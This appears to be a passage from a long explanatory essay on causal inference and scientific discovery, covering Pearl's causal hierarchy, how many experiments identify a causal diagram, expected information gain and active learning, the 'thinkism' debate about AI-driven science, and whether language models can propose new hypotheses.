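The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Seeing concerns P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x happened. Doing concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone makes x happen. Imagining concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Resistant patients all survive if they take a certain drug, and 70% survive without it. The other patients all die if they take the drug, but 30% would survive without it. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure.

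In the hospital's records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Yet 25% would survive if doctors gave it to everyone, and 40% would survive if they gave it to no one. The drug looks good in the records because most of the patients who received it were resistant.

A randomized trial would reveal this, but some questions at the level of imagining would remain open. Suppose that in a trial of another drug, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients survive. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. If a patient took it and died, he would have died anyway in the first case and lived without it in the second. No trial can distinguish these cases, because nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it.

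Bareinboim and his co-authors describe a system by a structural causal model, which contains a set of variables, a rule that determines each one from other variables and outside factors, and the probabilities of those factors. They prove the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which states that, for almost every such model, complete data from one level is not enough to answer some questions at the next level.

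"Almost every" means that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist between doing and imagining. If a lamp always does what its switch does, for example, experiments on it also determine what would have happened in each particular case. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing. For every model, another one produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

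The theorem applies to a learner who has data from the lower level and no other knowledge of how the system works. More data from that level or more computing can't make up for the missing knowledge. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against concluding from the theorem that observation can never answer a causal question.

The missing knowledge can also be hard to confirm. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that no statistical test can verify an assumption strong enough to let a learner answer counterfactual questions from experimental data in general. This holds even when the learner knows the order in which the variables take their values. Order doesn't settle the lamp question either, since a timer could flip the switch and then light the lamp a second later.

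### Assumptions that let observation suffice

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that working out the results of interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to describe associations. Researchers often draw these assumptions as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. If they know the diagram and have measured every common cause, they can calculate the effect of any intervention from observations alone.

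The hospital example needs less than this. Nobody recorded resistance, but it affected the doctors' decisions only through blood pressure, which they did record. Researchers can therefore use the back-door adjustment,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z),

where the sum runs over the values of z, here high or normal blood pressure. Among patients who took the drug, all of those with high blood pressure survived, but only 1.6% of those with normal blood pressure did. High blood pressure occurs in 23.75% of all patients. The formula gives 1 × 0.2375 + 0.016 × 0.7625, which is about 0.25, the same survival rate that a trial would find.

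The calculation would give the wrong answer if doctors had also noticed some unrecorded sign of resistance. The hospital's records might not show this, so someone has to know how the doctors made their decisions.

Researchers can sometimes estimate a treatment's effect despite a hidden common cause. If the treatment works only through an intermediate step that they have measured, and the hidden cause doesn't directly affect that step, they can estimate each part separately and combine the estimates. Pearl's *do-calculus*, a set of three rules for replacing statements about interventions with statements about observations, covers these cases. Researchers have proved that if a causal diagram and the observations determine an effect, these rules can derive it. Bareinboim (2025) describes the general procedure as an engine that takes a question, a set of assumptions and some data, and returns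 whether the question has a computable answer.

Assumptions about the form of the relationships can also help. Suppose one quantity is a fixed multiple of another plus independent noise. Fitting the line in the wrong direction usually leaves errors that depend on the quantity used to make the prediction, and this reveals which quantity is the cause. The exception is when everything follows a bell curve, because both directions then fit equally well. Ibeling and Icard note that observation can reveal the entire model when the relationships are straight lines, the noise doesn't follow a bell curve and there are no hidden common causes.

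In the lamp example, assuming there is no hidden common cause would rule out the timer immediately. But whether a hidden timer exists is the question in dispute, so the answer would come from the assumption, not from the logbook.

### How many experiments a causal diagram needs

Different diagrams can fit the same observations even when no variable is hidden. Suppose X is the result of a coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. Z copies X with a 10% error rate, and Y copies Z with the same error rate. If the arrows are reversed, Y is the coin toss, Z copies Y and X copies Z, and every combination of X, Y and Z is exactly as common as before. But if someone sets X to 1, Y will be 1 in 82% of cases under the original diagram and in only 50% under the reversed one.

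These diagrams are *Markov equivalent*, meaning that they imply the same independences among the variables. In both, once we know Z, learning X doesn't help us predict Y. In a diagram where X and Y both affect Z, learning X can help us predict Y once we know Z, even if it didn't before. For example, knowing whether a flashlight's battery is good may not help us predict whether its bulb works. But if the flashlight fails and the battery is good, the bulb is more likely to be broken. Observation can reveal this pattern, so it can sometimes determine the direction of an arrow.

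Three variables can form 25 causal diagrams without loops, and these fall into 11 groups of Markov equivalent diagrams. With enough observations, a learner can find the right group if there are no hidden common causes and no two effects cancel exactly. Choosing a diagram within the group requires an experiment or a further assumption.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it could take to identify which variables affect which. Randomizing a variable cuts it off from its usual causes. If B still varies with A when A is randomized, then A affects B. If it doesn't, B may affect A or there may be no link, and researchers need another experiment in which A is not randomized.

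If researchers can randomize only one variable at a time, finding the diagram for N variables takes at most N − 1 experiments. If they can randomize any number at once, it takes at most log₂N + 1, with the logarithm rounded down and passive observation counted as an experiment. For 1,000 variables, the maximum falls from 999 to 10.

With eight variables, for instance, researchers could run three experiments, randomizing variables 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the first, 1, 2, 5 and 6 in the second, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 in the third. For any two variables, at least one of these experiments randomizes one but not the other. All three randomize variable 1, so researchers also need to observe the undisturbed system to find out what affects that variable.

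Intermediate cases matter in fields such as genetics, where researchers may be able to suppress only a few genes at a time. For 16 variables, researchers need at most 15 experiments if they can randomize one variable at a time, seven if they can randomize four at a time, and five if there is no limit.

These totals rest on the assumption that each experiment is large enough to reveal every independence exactly. Eberhardt and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, so their result doesn't cover the hidden timer.

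### Actions that nobody took

The switch was on in half of the logbook's entries, although nobody had forced it. Other records don't contain the action of interest at all. Missing actions are a central problem in offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to make decisions from a log of past decisions without trying any actions itself.

Suppose a clinic has given patients either 10 or 20 milligrams of a drug, and a system has to estimate the effect of 40 milligrams from the clinic's records. The records are equally probable whatever that effect is, so they don't change the relative odds of different answers. This would be true even if the clinic had assigned the doses at random, which would have ruled out hidden common causes of dose and outcome.

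Researchers express the requirement as a *coverage condition*. Let μ(a | s) be the probability that the people who made the log took action a in situation s, and let π(a | s) be the probability under the new way of deciding. Coverage requires μ(a | s) to be above zero wherever π(a | s) is. A stronger version also limits the ratio π(a | s)/μ(a | s).

The ratio matters because a standard estimate of how well the new method would do is

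(1/n) Σ rᵢ π(aᵢ | sᵢ)/μ(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where n is the number of entries and rᵢ is the outcome of entry i. Suppose the clinic gave 40 milligrams to a random 1% of its patients and the new method would give it to everyone. Each patient in that 1% then counts 100 times and all the others count zero times, so 1,000 entries provide only about ten useful ones. If the clinic never gave 40 milligrams, there are none.

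Long plans make coverage harder. If a plan has ten steps and the people in the log took the planned action half the time at each step, only about one logged sequence in 1,024 follows the whole plan.

A system that chooses the action with the highest estimated value may be choosing the one it has overestimated most, because its estimates for actions outside the log are extrapolations. Developers therefore often make such systems give lower scores to actions that are rare in the log. This makes the systems safer, but it also keeps them close to what people have already tried.

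Bareinboim and his co-authors use a definition of identifiability that similarly requires every combination of the recorded variables to have a probability above zero. Back-door adjustment would have failed in the hospital example if doctors had never given the drug to patients with normal blood pressure. It would fail for the lamp even if the logbook included the timer, because the switch was never on while the timer was off.

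Someone who knows how the drug works might still be able to predict the effect of 40 milligrams. Without that knowledge, many dose curves fit the results for 10 and 20 milligrams, just as many formulas fit the squares of the numbers from 0 to 10.

### Text that reports experiments

The main objection to applying this argument to language models is that text also reports the results of interventions. One sentence saying that someone forced the switch on and the lamp stayed dark would settle whether the switch turns on the lamp.

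Such a sentence can be strong evidence even if readers have some doubt about it. Suppose reports of this kind get the lamp's state wrong 1% of the time. The chance of reading that the lamp stayed dark is then 1% if the switch controls the lamp and 50% if the timer does. The report therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the timer by 50. A million entries in the logbook don't change those odds.

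This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that people can't answer every question at the level of doing without some knowledge from that level. They can get this knowledge by running an experiment or by reading about one.

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a loophole in the theorem. One of its examples is a correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head. A learner with only these figures can't rule out that chocolate produces laureates, but one that has also read that national wealth explains both can infer that handing out chocolate would not produce more laureates. The model still only observes, but the text it observes contains facts about interventions.

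"Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal" argues that language models recite causal facts without understanding them. It conjectures that a model answers a causal question correctly only when its training data contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training loss. Proving this would require tracing where the causal statements in the training data came from, which the paper concedes is close to impossible, so it tests how well models answer causal questions instead.

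Their results give the conjecture some support. GPT-3's answers about which variables affect which could change considerably when the researchers reworded the question. In another test, they matched each question to the closest statement in a database of causal facts. This worked well when the database contained a nearly identical fact, such as "smoking causes cancer", but was unreliable when they could not confirm that it contained a related one.

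Other results from the same study count against the conjecture. The researchers asked six questions about causal chains between invented things, such as quabs and wahrgs. GPT-4 answered all six correctly, while GPT-3 answered none. GPT-4's training data can't have contained facts about quabs, so it must have worked out the answers from the statements in the question. Zečević and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had seen some of their other questions during training, because an earlier version of the paper was online. That might explain its scores on those questions, but drawing on general practice with causal-chain puzzles is still different from reciting a fact.

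The dispute also concerns a well-known collection of 108 pairs of variables, where the task is to say which variable in each pair is the cause. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models did very well on it. Zečević and his co-authors reply that the models saw only the names of the variables, not the measurements. They add that the creators of the collection don't guarantee its answers, and that some pairs, such as the week of a measurement and the protein content of cows' milk, hardly make sense as cause and effect. They have a good case that high scores on this test don't show an ability to infer causes from data. However, knowledge that a doctor gets from a textbook, such as that smoking causes cancer, is no less useful because the doctor didn't infer it from data.

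Recitation also can't explain GPT-5's success in the nexiom study, since no text had described that machine. GPT-5 may have learned from text how to experiment, but it still needed the test results.

A more lasting concern is that many written claims about causes are guesses from correlations. A report of an experiment is much better evidence than a bare statement that one thing causes another.

### What stays closed to a reader

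A reader doesn't always need a report of the exact experiment. Suppose one trial has measured how often fish oil thins patients' blood, and another has measured how often thinner blood prevents attacks of Raynaud's. If the oil affects attacks only through the blood, and no hidden factor influences both the blood and the attacks, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(z)) P(z | do(x)),

where x is taking the oil, z is the state of the blood and y is having no attacks. If the oil thins the blood of 80% of patients, and attacks stop in 60% of patients with thinned blood and 10% of the others, the oil should stop attacks in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50% of patients. Nobody would have needed to give fish oil to a single person with Raynaud's. Swanson's sources did not go this far, because their findings about the blood of people with Raynaud's were only observations.

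A reader therefore cannot answer a causal question when different answers fit every reported observation and experiment, and nothing known about the mechanism rules any of them out. An intervention could settle the question, but either nobody has tried it or nobody has reported the result. If a company runs a trial and doesn't publish it, people outside the company still can't answer the question. Questions about what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment can remain unanswered even after every possible trial.

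The reader may still be able to work out which experiment is missing by comparing the two explanations of the lamp, which imply different results when someone forces the switch.

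## What an experiment adds, and how far knowledge can replace it

Several experiments might distinguish between explanations that fit the same record, but some will reveal much more than others. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), the British statistician Dennis Lindley showed how to compare experiments before running any of them.

### Expected information gain

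The bits in the nexiom task measured what a test had revealed once its result was in. Lindley's measure, now called *expected information gain*, averages over the results that might come up:

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | ξ) H(θ | y, ξ).

Here θ is whatever the hypotheses disagree about, ξ is the design of the experiment and y is its result. H(θ) is the learner's present uncertainty, −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ), which is 10 bits for 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and zero for someone who is certain. H(θ | y, ξ) is the uncertainty that would remain after result y. The sum weights each result by P(y | ξ), the learner's current probability for that result. By this measure, forcing the switch once in the lamp example, with even odds between the switch and the timer, is expected to provide about 0.31 bits of information.

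The same quantity can be written another way:

EIG(ξ) = H(y | ξ) − Σ P(θ) H(y | θ, ξ).

This is the learner's uncertainty about the result, minus the average uncertainty of someone who already knew the right hypothesis. A good experiment is one whose result the learner can't predict but could if they knew the right hypothesis. Tossing a fair coin would teach the learner nothing about Raynaud's disease. The result is as unpredictable as a yes-or-no result can be, but knowing the right theory of the disease wouldn't help anyone predict it.

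Lindley had in mind experiments that people run to gain knowledge, not to reach a decision. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that his reasons did not come from decision theory, and that José Bernardo supplied a decision-theoretic justification in 1979.

### Choosing tests and receiving data

Suppose a drug works only above some threshold dose, and a laboratory can test any of 1,023 doses. The threshold may lie below the lowest dose, above the highest or between two neighbors, so there are 1,024 possible positions. If the laboratory tests the middle dose, 512 positions remain whatever the result, so the test yields one bit of information. Halving the range each time finds the threshold in ten tests.

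Now suppose the doses arrive at random, with repeats, as they might in data that somebody else collected. To locate a threshold between two doses, the laboratory needs results for both. On average, one of them appears after about 512 draws and the other takes another 1,023, for a total of about 1,535.

A random dose is a reasonable first test, yielding about 0.72 bits on average, but random testing becomes wasteful as the range narrows. Once the laboratory has narrowed the threshold to 32 neighboring positions, only 31 of the 1,023 doses could narrow it further, so 97% of random tests provide no new information.

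Much of the saving comes from seeing each result before choosing the next dose. A laboratory that had to order all its tests in advance would need to test all 1,023 doses to be sure of finding the threshold, because two neighboring threshold positions give different results at only one dose. It could instead test 31 evenly spaced doses, then the 31 doses in the gap that contains the threshold. That takes 62 tests but only two rounds. If each test takes a month, the laboratory has its answer in two months, compared with ten when testing one dose at a time.

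Halving also assumes that every reading is right. If 10% are wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 35%, and a single wrong one sends the search permanently into the wrong half. The survey *Active Learning* (2020) says that plain binary search works badly with even a little noise. A better method keeps a probability for every position, updates them all after each reading, and tests the dose with half of the probability on either side. Such a test yields at most 0.53 bits, the same as the note about a coin toss from a witness who is right 90% of the time. Removing ten bits of uncertainty therefore takes at least about 19 tests on average (10/0.53).

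### When choosing helps

In machine learning, a *passive* learner receives cases with their answers, while an *active* learner chooses which cases to get answers for. Let ε be the share of future cases that the learned rule may get wrong. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), to learn a threshold without noise, a passive learner needs a number of answers at least proportional to 1/ε, while an active learner needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). Reducing the permitted error from 1% to 0.1% thus multiplies the passive learner's requirement by ten, but adds only three or four answers to the active learner's.

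*Activized Learning* (2011) shows how a learner can need fewer tests. A learner with *m* untested cases can put them in order, use log₂(*m*) + 1 tests to find the point where the answer changes, and infer the other answers. Any method designed for *m* answered cases can then use the completed list.

This works because one answer implies many others. If dose 300 works, so does every higher dose. But suppose exactly one of the 1,023 doses works, and the rest are too weak or too strong. A failed test then rules out only the dose that failed. The first test gives about 0.01 bits of information, and finding the right dose takes about 512 tests on average, whatever order the laboratory tests them in. Picking a dose at random each time takes about 1,023 tests on average because doses can be repeated, so choosing which dose to test helps only by avoiding repeats.

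*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Dana Angluin, 1987) considers a learner trying to work out the rules of a machine with a limited number of internal states. The learner can ask whether the machine accepts a particular sequence of inputs. It can also propose a complete description of the machine, which a teacher either confirms or refutes with a sequence for which it fails. Angluin proved that her method always finds the smallest correct description, and that the work grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Finding the smallest description that fits a fixed list of examples is much harder, and no known method does it efficiently for every list.

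The counterexamples matter a great deal. Someone trying codes on a four-digit lock rules out one of 10,000 possibilities at a time. But if they propose that no code opens the lock, the teacher has to answer with the code that does. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) reports that asking for counterexamples can be exponentially more powerful than asking for answers to chosen cases, for instance when the right answers form an interval on a line. An experimenter can't get counterexamples from nature on request, although a search of published results sometimes turns one up.

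Noise can also limit the benefit. The faulty readings in the dose example did little harm because they affected every dose equally and further tests could average them out. The problem is worse when no available rule fits every case. If even the best rule gets a share η of cases wrong, an active learner needs on the order of η²/ε² answers to find a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 100 answers when η is 10% and ε is 1%, and about 10,000 when ε is 0.1%.

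For two decades it was unclear whether choosing what to test always helps under these conditions. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, proved that it does, for every class of rules. Choosing multiplies the largest term in the number of answers needed by a factor proportional to η, the best rule's error rate. If the best rule errs in 10% of cases, an active learner might need something like a tenth as many answers as a passive one. That would be a large saving for a laboratory, but far smaller than the drop from 1,535 tests to ten.

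### Exploring and exploiting

Expected information gain does not measure what a test costs or what else the same effort could achieve. This matters when what happens to the people or materials in an experiment also counts as a result.

Suppose a clinic has 100 patients and a standard treatment that cures 55% of them. A new treatment cures either 80% or 20%, with even odds, so its expected cure rate is 50%. A doctor who always uses the treatment with the better expected rate will never try the new one, and will cure 55 patients on average.

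She could instead give the new treatment to one patient first. If he recovers, the odds that the treatment is the 80% version rise to four to one and its expected cure rate rises to 68%, so she gives it to everyone else. If he doesn't, she returns to the standard treatment. This plan cures about 61 patients on average, although the first patient has a slightly worse chance than he might have had.

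Maximizing information would do worse than either plan. The standard treatment's cure rate is already known, so using it would provide no information. Every patient would therefore get the new treatment, and on average only 50 would recover.

Researchers call this the conflict between exploring, which improves later choices, and exploiting, which uses what one already knows. In 1933, William Thompson proposed a compromise in which the doctor picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, then gives the treatment that would be best if it were true. She will try the new treatment often while it looks promising and rarely once it starts to fail. How much exploring is worthwhile depends on how many patients are still to come, since exploring with the last patient cannot improve any later choice.

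### Hypotheses missing from the list

A learner can calculate expected gain only over the hypotheses it has listed. If the truth isn't among them, the calculation can make the learner very confident in the wrong experiments.

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of fitting a straight line. Under that model, the most informative tests are always at the two ends of the range, because they fix the slope most precisely. If a drug helped at medium doses but did nothing at very low or very high ones, a laboratory that assumed a straight line would keep testing the extremes, find no difference between them, and become more and more certain that the drug has no effect.

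The same flaw affects experiments for which every listed hypothesis predicts the same result with certainty. Their expected gain is zero, so the calculation never selects them, even though a surprising result would show that every hypothesis on the list is wrong. Rainforth and colleagues say that adaptive methods sometimes get stuck choosing nearly identical tests, and that researchers have proposed only a few practical remedies. One precaution is to use some tests to check predictions that nobody doubts.

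### What reading saves

A learner's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before new evidence arrives, and reading can improve it. If published work on similar drugs narrows the possible positions of the threshold from 1,024 to 32, the laboratory needs five tests instead of ten, because reading has supplied five of the ten bits required. Reading can replace the tests entirely only if it leaves a single position.

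How many experiments reading saves depends on the problem. In the version where exactly one dose works, narrowing 1,023 candidates to 32 cuts the average search from about 512 tests to about 16. Good background knowledge is therefore most valuable when choosing experiments cleverly helps least. Screening materials or drug molecules is often closer to this case, since one compound's failure may reveal little about the next.

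The published work may also be wrong. If the true threshold lies above the 32 positions, the drug will fail all five tests, and the search will settle on the highest position in the range. One more test just above the range would reveal the mistake.

Keeping some doubt adds very little to the laboratory's uncertainty. If it gives the 32 positions a combined probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% over the other 992, its uncertainty is 5.13 bits instead of five. If it gave the other 992 no probability and the true position was among them, it could never correct the mistake by Bayes' rule, however many readings went against it.

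### Thinking in place of measuring

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" on his blog, The Technium, for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was criticizing the idea that a superhuman AI would bring almost instant progress. He argued that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature, or get from past nuclear experiments to working fusion in a day. *The Thinkism Fallacy*, also on The Technium, restates the argument and adds that data, experience and creativity also solve problems.

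Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued nearly the opposite in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In the story, a very intelligent humanity receives an unexplained signal at one bit per second. Within about five hours, people notice that the signal has begun to nearly repeat itself, and they start looking for a picture in the similarities between neighboring groups of bits. Yudkowsky argued that people extract only a small part of the information in their observations. He claimed that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* responds to this claim in detail.

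Three frames are enough to show that the apple accelerates. But near the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory changes Newton's prediction by less than one part in a billion, which is too small a difference to show in an image a thousand pixels high. The frames may contain millions of bits, but almost none of them help decide between the two theories. Yudkowsky said only that the reasoner would be considering general relativity, perhaps not as its favorite hypothesis. His claim is about inventing hypotheses, while Kelly's is mostly about finding out which are true.

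The actual history partly supports each of them. Einstein's theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had identified in the 1850s, so some of the evidence was already on record. Testing his prediction that the Sun bends starlight required new observations, which astronomers made during an eclipse in 1919.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the question more usefully in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much an extra worker adds to a farm whose land stays the same. Amodei similarly asks how much more a field would achieve with more intelligence if everything else stayed the same, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". He accepts that cells and animals take time to grow and that some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have too few measurements to choose between their many theories. He still thinks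 AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, partly because better researchers would find ways around these limits.

If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, instant thinking only doubles its speed. To go ten times faster, it must also cut the waiting to a fifth of its original length. It might need fewer experiments, or run many at once, as the laboratory did when it replaced ten rounds of tests with two. Kelly and Amodei agree that experiments remain necessary but disagree about how far intelligence can reduce the waiting. The answer probably differs between a field that can run thousands of cheap tests at once and one that has to follow patients for years.

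AI research offers some data on this, because its experiments are mostly training runs and computing power limits how many a company can do. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used figures from four leading AI companies to estimate whether more research effort can make up for less computing power. They found that it could in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter at the frontier. The data doesn't yet support either side, because the answer depends so heavily on how one counts an experiment.

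### Language models that propose, calculations that choose

Murphy (2026) argues in *Model Discovery Agent* that because laboratory tests and clinical trials are expensive, the practical problem is to find a good enough model of a system in as few experiments as possible. A language model can help by suggesting formulas to consider, based on what it has read, and Lindley's measure can then be used to choose the test.

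*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, October 2026) presents one such method. Its example is a drug that slows down an enzyme. The drug may compete with the molecule the enzyme acts on, or attach to the enzyme elsewhere. Both explanations may fit the early measurements, but they predict different reaction rates when a scientist adds a large amount of the molecule.

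The method starts by asking a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, for 12 formulas with unknown constants. A separate numerical program fits the constants and calculates each formula's *evidence*,

Z = ∫ P(data | θ, m) P(θ | m) dθ,

where m is the formula and θ its constants. This is the average probability that the formula gives to the data, over all the values its constants might plausibly have had beforehand. A very flexible formula can fit almost anything with the right constants, but most of its possible constants fit badly, so its average tends to be low. Each formula's share of the total evidence becomes its probability.

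The program then picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain about the formula and its constants together. After the result comes in, it recalculates everything and shows the language model the probabilities and where each formula fits poorly. The language model proposes three more formulas, and the program keeps the best 12 overall.

These regular proposals address the problem of missing hypotheses. In one run, the right formula, 1 − e^(−kx), was added to the list only after nine observations. Without a new proposal, no amount of data could have raised its probability, because the method assigns probabilities only to formulas on the list.

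Yuh and colleagues tested the method on four sets of simulated problems, with 18 to 34 observations per problem. On all four sets, its final prediction error was lower than that of Opus 5.5 predicting results directly. It also did better than other research agents built on the same model. On three sets, it sometimes recovered the exact formula, while its main rival, LLM-AutoSciLab, never did. The comparison is weakest on BoxingGym, a set of ecological and statistical problems, where LLM-AutoSciLab produced usable predictions in only eight of 15 runs.

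A further test separated judging formulas from inventing them. Opus 5.5 and the numerical program saw the same 20 randomly chosen observations, then chose from the same 12 formulas, which always included the right one.

| Simulated problems | Right formula chosen by Opus 5.5 | Right formula chosen by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChemBench (enzyme reactions) | 89 of 90 | 87 of 90 |
| BoxingGym (ecology and statistics) | 5 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
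| ForceBench (forces and motion) | 15 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| NewtonBench (altered physical laws) | 63 of 70 | 55 of 70 |

The calculation made 184 right choices overall to the language model's 172, but the language model was ahead on two of the four sets. The calculation's average advantage was clearer in prediction, where choosing by evidence and fitting the constants numerically gave about a fifth of the error that Opus 5.5 made when predicting results directly.

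Choosing the experiments well also helped. In an earlier set of runs, choosing them by expected information gain gave about half the final error of choosing them at random on enzyme reactions, and less than a fifth on BoxingGym. In the newer runs on forces and motion, it had a large advantage partway through, but random choice nearly caught up by the end.

Yuh and colleagues hid the variable names and, on every set except ForceBench, withheld descriptions of the task. Opus 5.5 therefore could not recall a textbook equation from a label such as "enzyme", but it could still draw on its general knowledge of which formulas tend to describe nature. The observations in all four sets came from simulators, and the researchers leave tests in real laboratories to future work.

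Murphy's method, from August, is similar but prompts the language model for new formulas only when the existing ones predict badly, and it also gives the model the meanings of the variables. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the method used data from six episodes of meals and insulin doses per patient, four of which it had chosen. It then predicted blood sugar after new combinations more accurately than the alternatives it was tested against. But when a simulated reaction rate followed a power of the concentration, after 15 observations the method wrongly chose a curve that levels off. It missed the benchmark's accuracy standard, which LLM-AutoSciLab met.

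## Forming a hypothesis that no text contains

An experiment can only decide between hypotheses that someone has thought of. In the model-discovery studies, Opus 5.5 built its candidate formulas from familiar parts, such as powers and exponentials. Some scientific advances have required a law that no existing text stated, and researchers disagree about whether a text-trained model could propose one.

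### Choosing and inventing explanations

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the word *abduction* for reasoning from a surprising observation to a possible explanation, and distinguished it from deduction and induction. Suppose a sprinkler wets the grass whenever it runs. Someone who knows this, and knows that the sprinkler ran last night, can deduce that the grass is wet. Someone who has heard it run on many nights and found wet grass each morning can infer the rule by induction. Someone who knows the rule and finds wet grass can guess by abduction that the sprinkler ran, but the guess may be wrong because rain also wets grass.

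One way to form a hypothesis is to pick the most likely of several known causes, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy accepts that language models can do this, but thinks they can't invent a cause that nobody has described before.

Familiar kinds of explanation often work. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. The right explanation was Einstein's general relativity, in which matter and energy curve space and time.

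Einstein's law was new, but many of its parts were not. In its final form it reads

Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ.

The left side describes curvature, using mathematics that Bernhard Riemann developed in the 19th century. On the right, Tᵢₖ describes matter and energy, and Einstein took it from the physicist Max von Laue. The new claim was that one side determines the other. Inventing a hypothesis can therefore involve much recombination, and the hard part may be seeing which parts belong together and why.

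### The case that language models can't jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses general relativity to argue that current language models are missing a step. He starts with a diagram from Einstein's letter to Maurice Solovine. In it, a curved line jumps from sense experience to a set of axioms, the assumptions a theory starts from. Logic then leads from the axioms to particular statements, which people can compare with experience. Zahavy thinks AI already does induction well and is quickly mastering deduction, but that neither can make the jump from experience to axioms.

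He argues that induction couldn't have produced general relativity because almost no data contradicted Newton. The only known anomaly was Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun was shifting by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted. That is less than a ten-millionth of the angle the planet travels in that time. A system trained to reduce prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct.

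It could also have removed the error without a new theory. In 1894, the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's orbit would fit if gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2.

Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915. The model might even have avoided Einstein's worst mistake, which took two years to correct. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. But deduction can't supply the assumptions it starts from.

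In Zahavy's view, the main assumption came from an imagined bodily experience. In 1907, Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating steadily through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that within a small region, gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Gravity must therefore bend light, because a light ray crossing the elevator would look curved to the physicist inside.

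Zahavy calls this *manipulative abduction*, which means reaching a hypothesis by acting on a mental model. He argues that language models can't do it because they handle the words of physics without the experience that gives them meaning. As a remedy, he suggests simulated worlds that respond to a system's actions, such as DeepMind's Genie. In such a world, a system could cut the elevator's cable and see what happens, which it can't do with a video.

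### Clues that were already in print

Newton's theory of gravity made some wrong predictions, and it also contradicted special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. In Newton's theory, the Sun's pull on the Earth depends on the distance between them at that moment, so if the Sun moved, its pull on the Earth would change instantly. Special relativity doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light, which takes about eight minutes to get here from the Sun. Anyone who read both theories could have found this contradiction without making any measurements.

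Zahavy concedes that an AI searching the literature for inconsistencies could have noticed that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light in the equations of electromagnetism. But he argues that finding a contradiction is different from resolving it.

History supports him on that point. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström also looked for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity, and by 1913 he had one. It predicted that gravity would not bend light, and it got Mercury's orbit wrong. Physicists knew from the contradiction where to look, but more than one theory could resolve it.

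The record contained another clue. In Newton's physics, a falling object obeys

mᵢa = m_g g,

where mᵢ is its resistance to acceleration, m_g is the mass that gravity acts on, a is its acceleration and g is the strength of gravity. Everything falls at the same rate only if the two masses are always equal. Experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory gave no reason for it. A reader could ask why two separate quantities always match, even though every prediction was correct.

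Zahavy considers the suggestion that Einstein was looking for a simpler theory. He replies that Einstein worked through complicated and mistaken equations, so the simplicity was visible only at the end. This is a good reason to think the search was hard, but the texts could still have given Einstein a reason to begin it.

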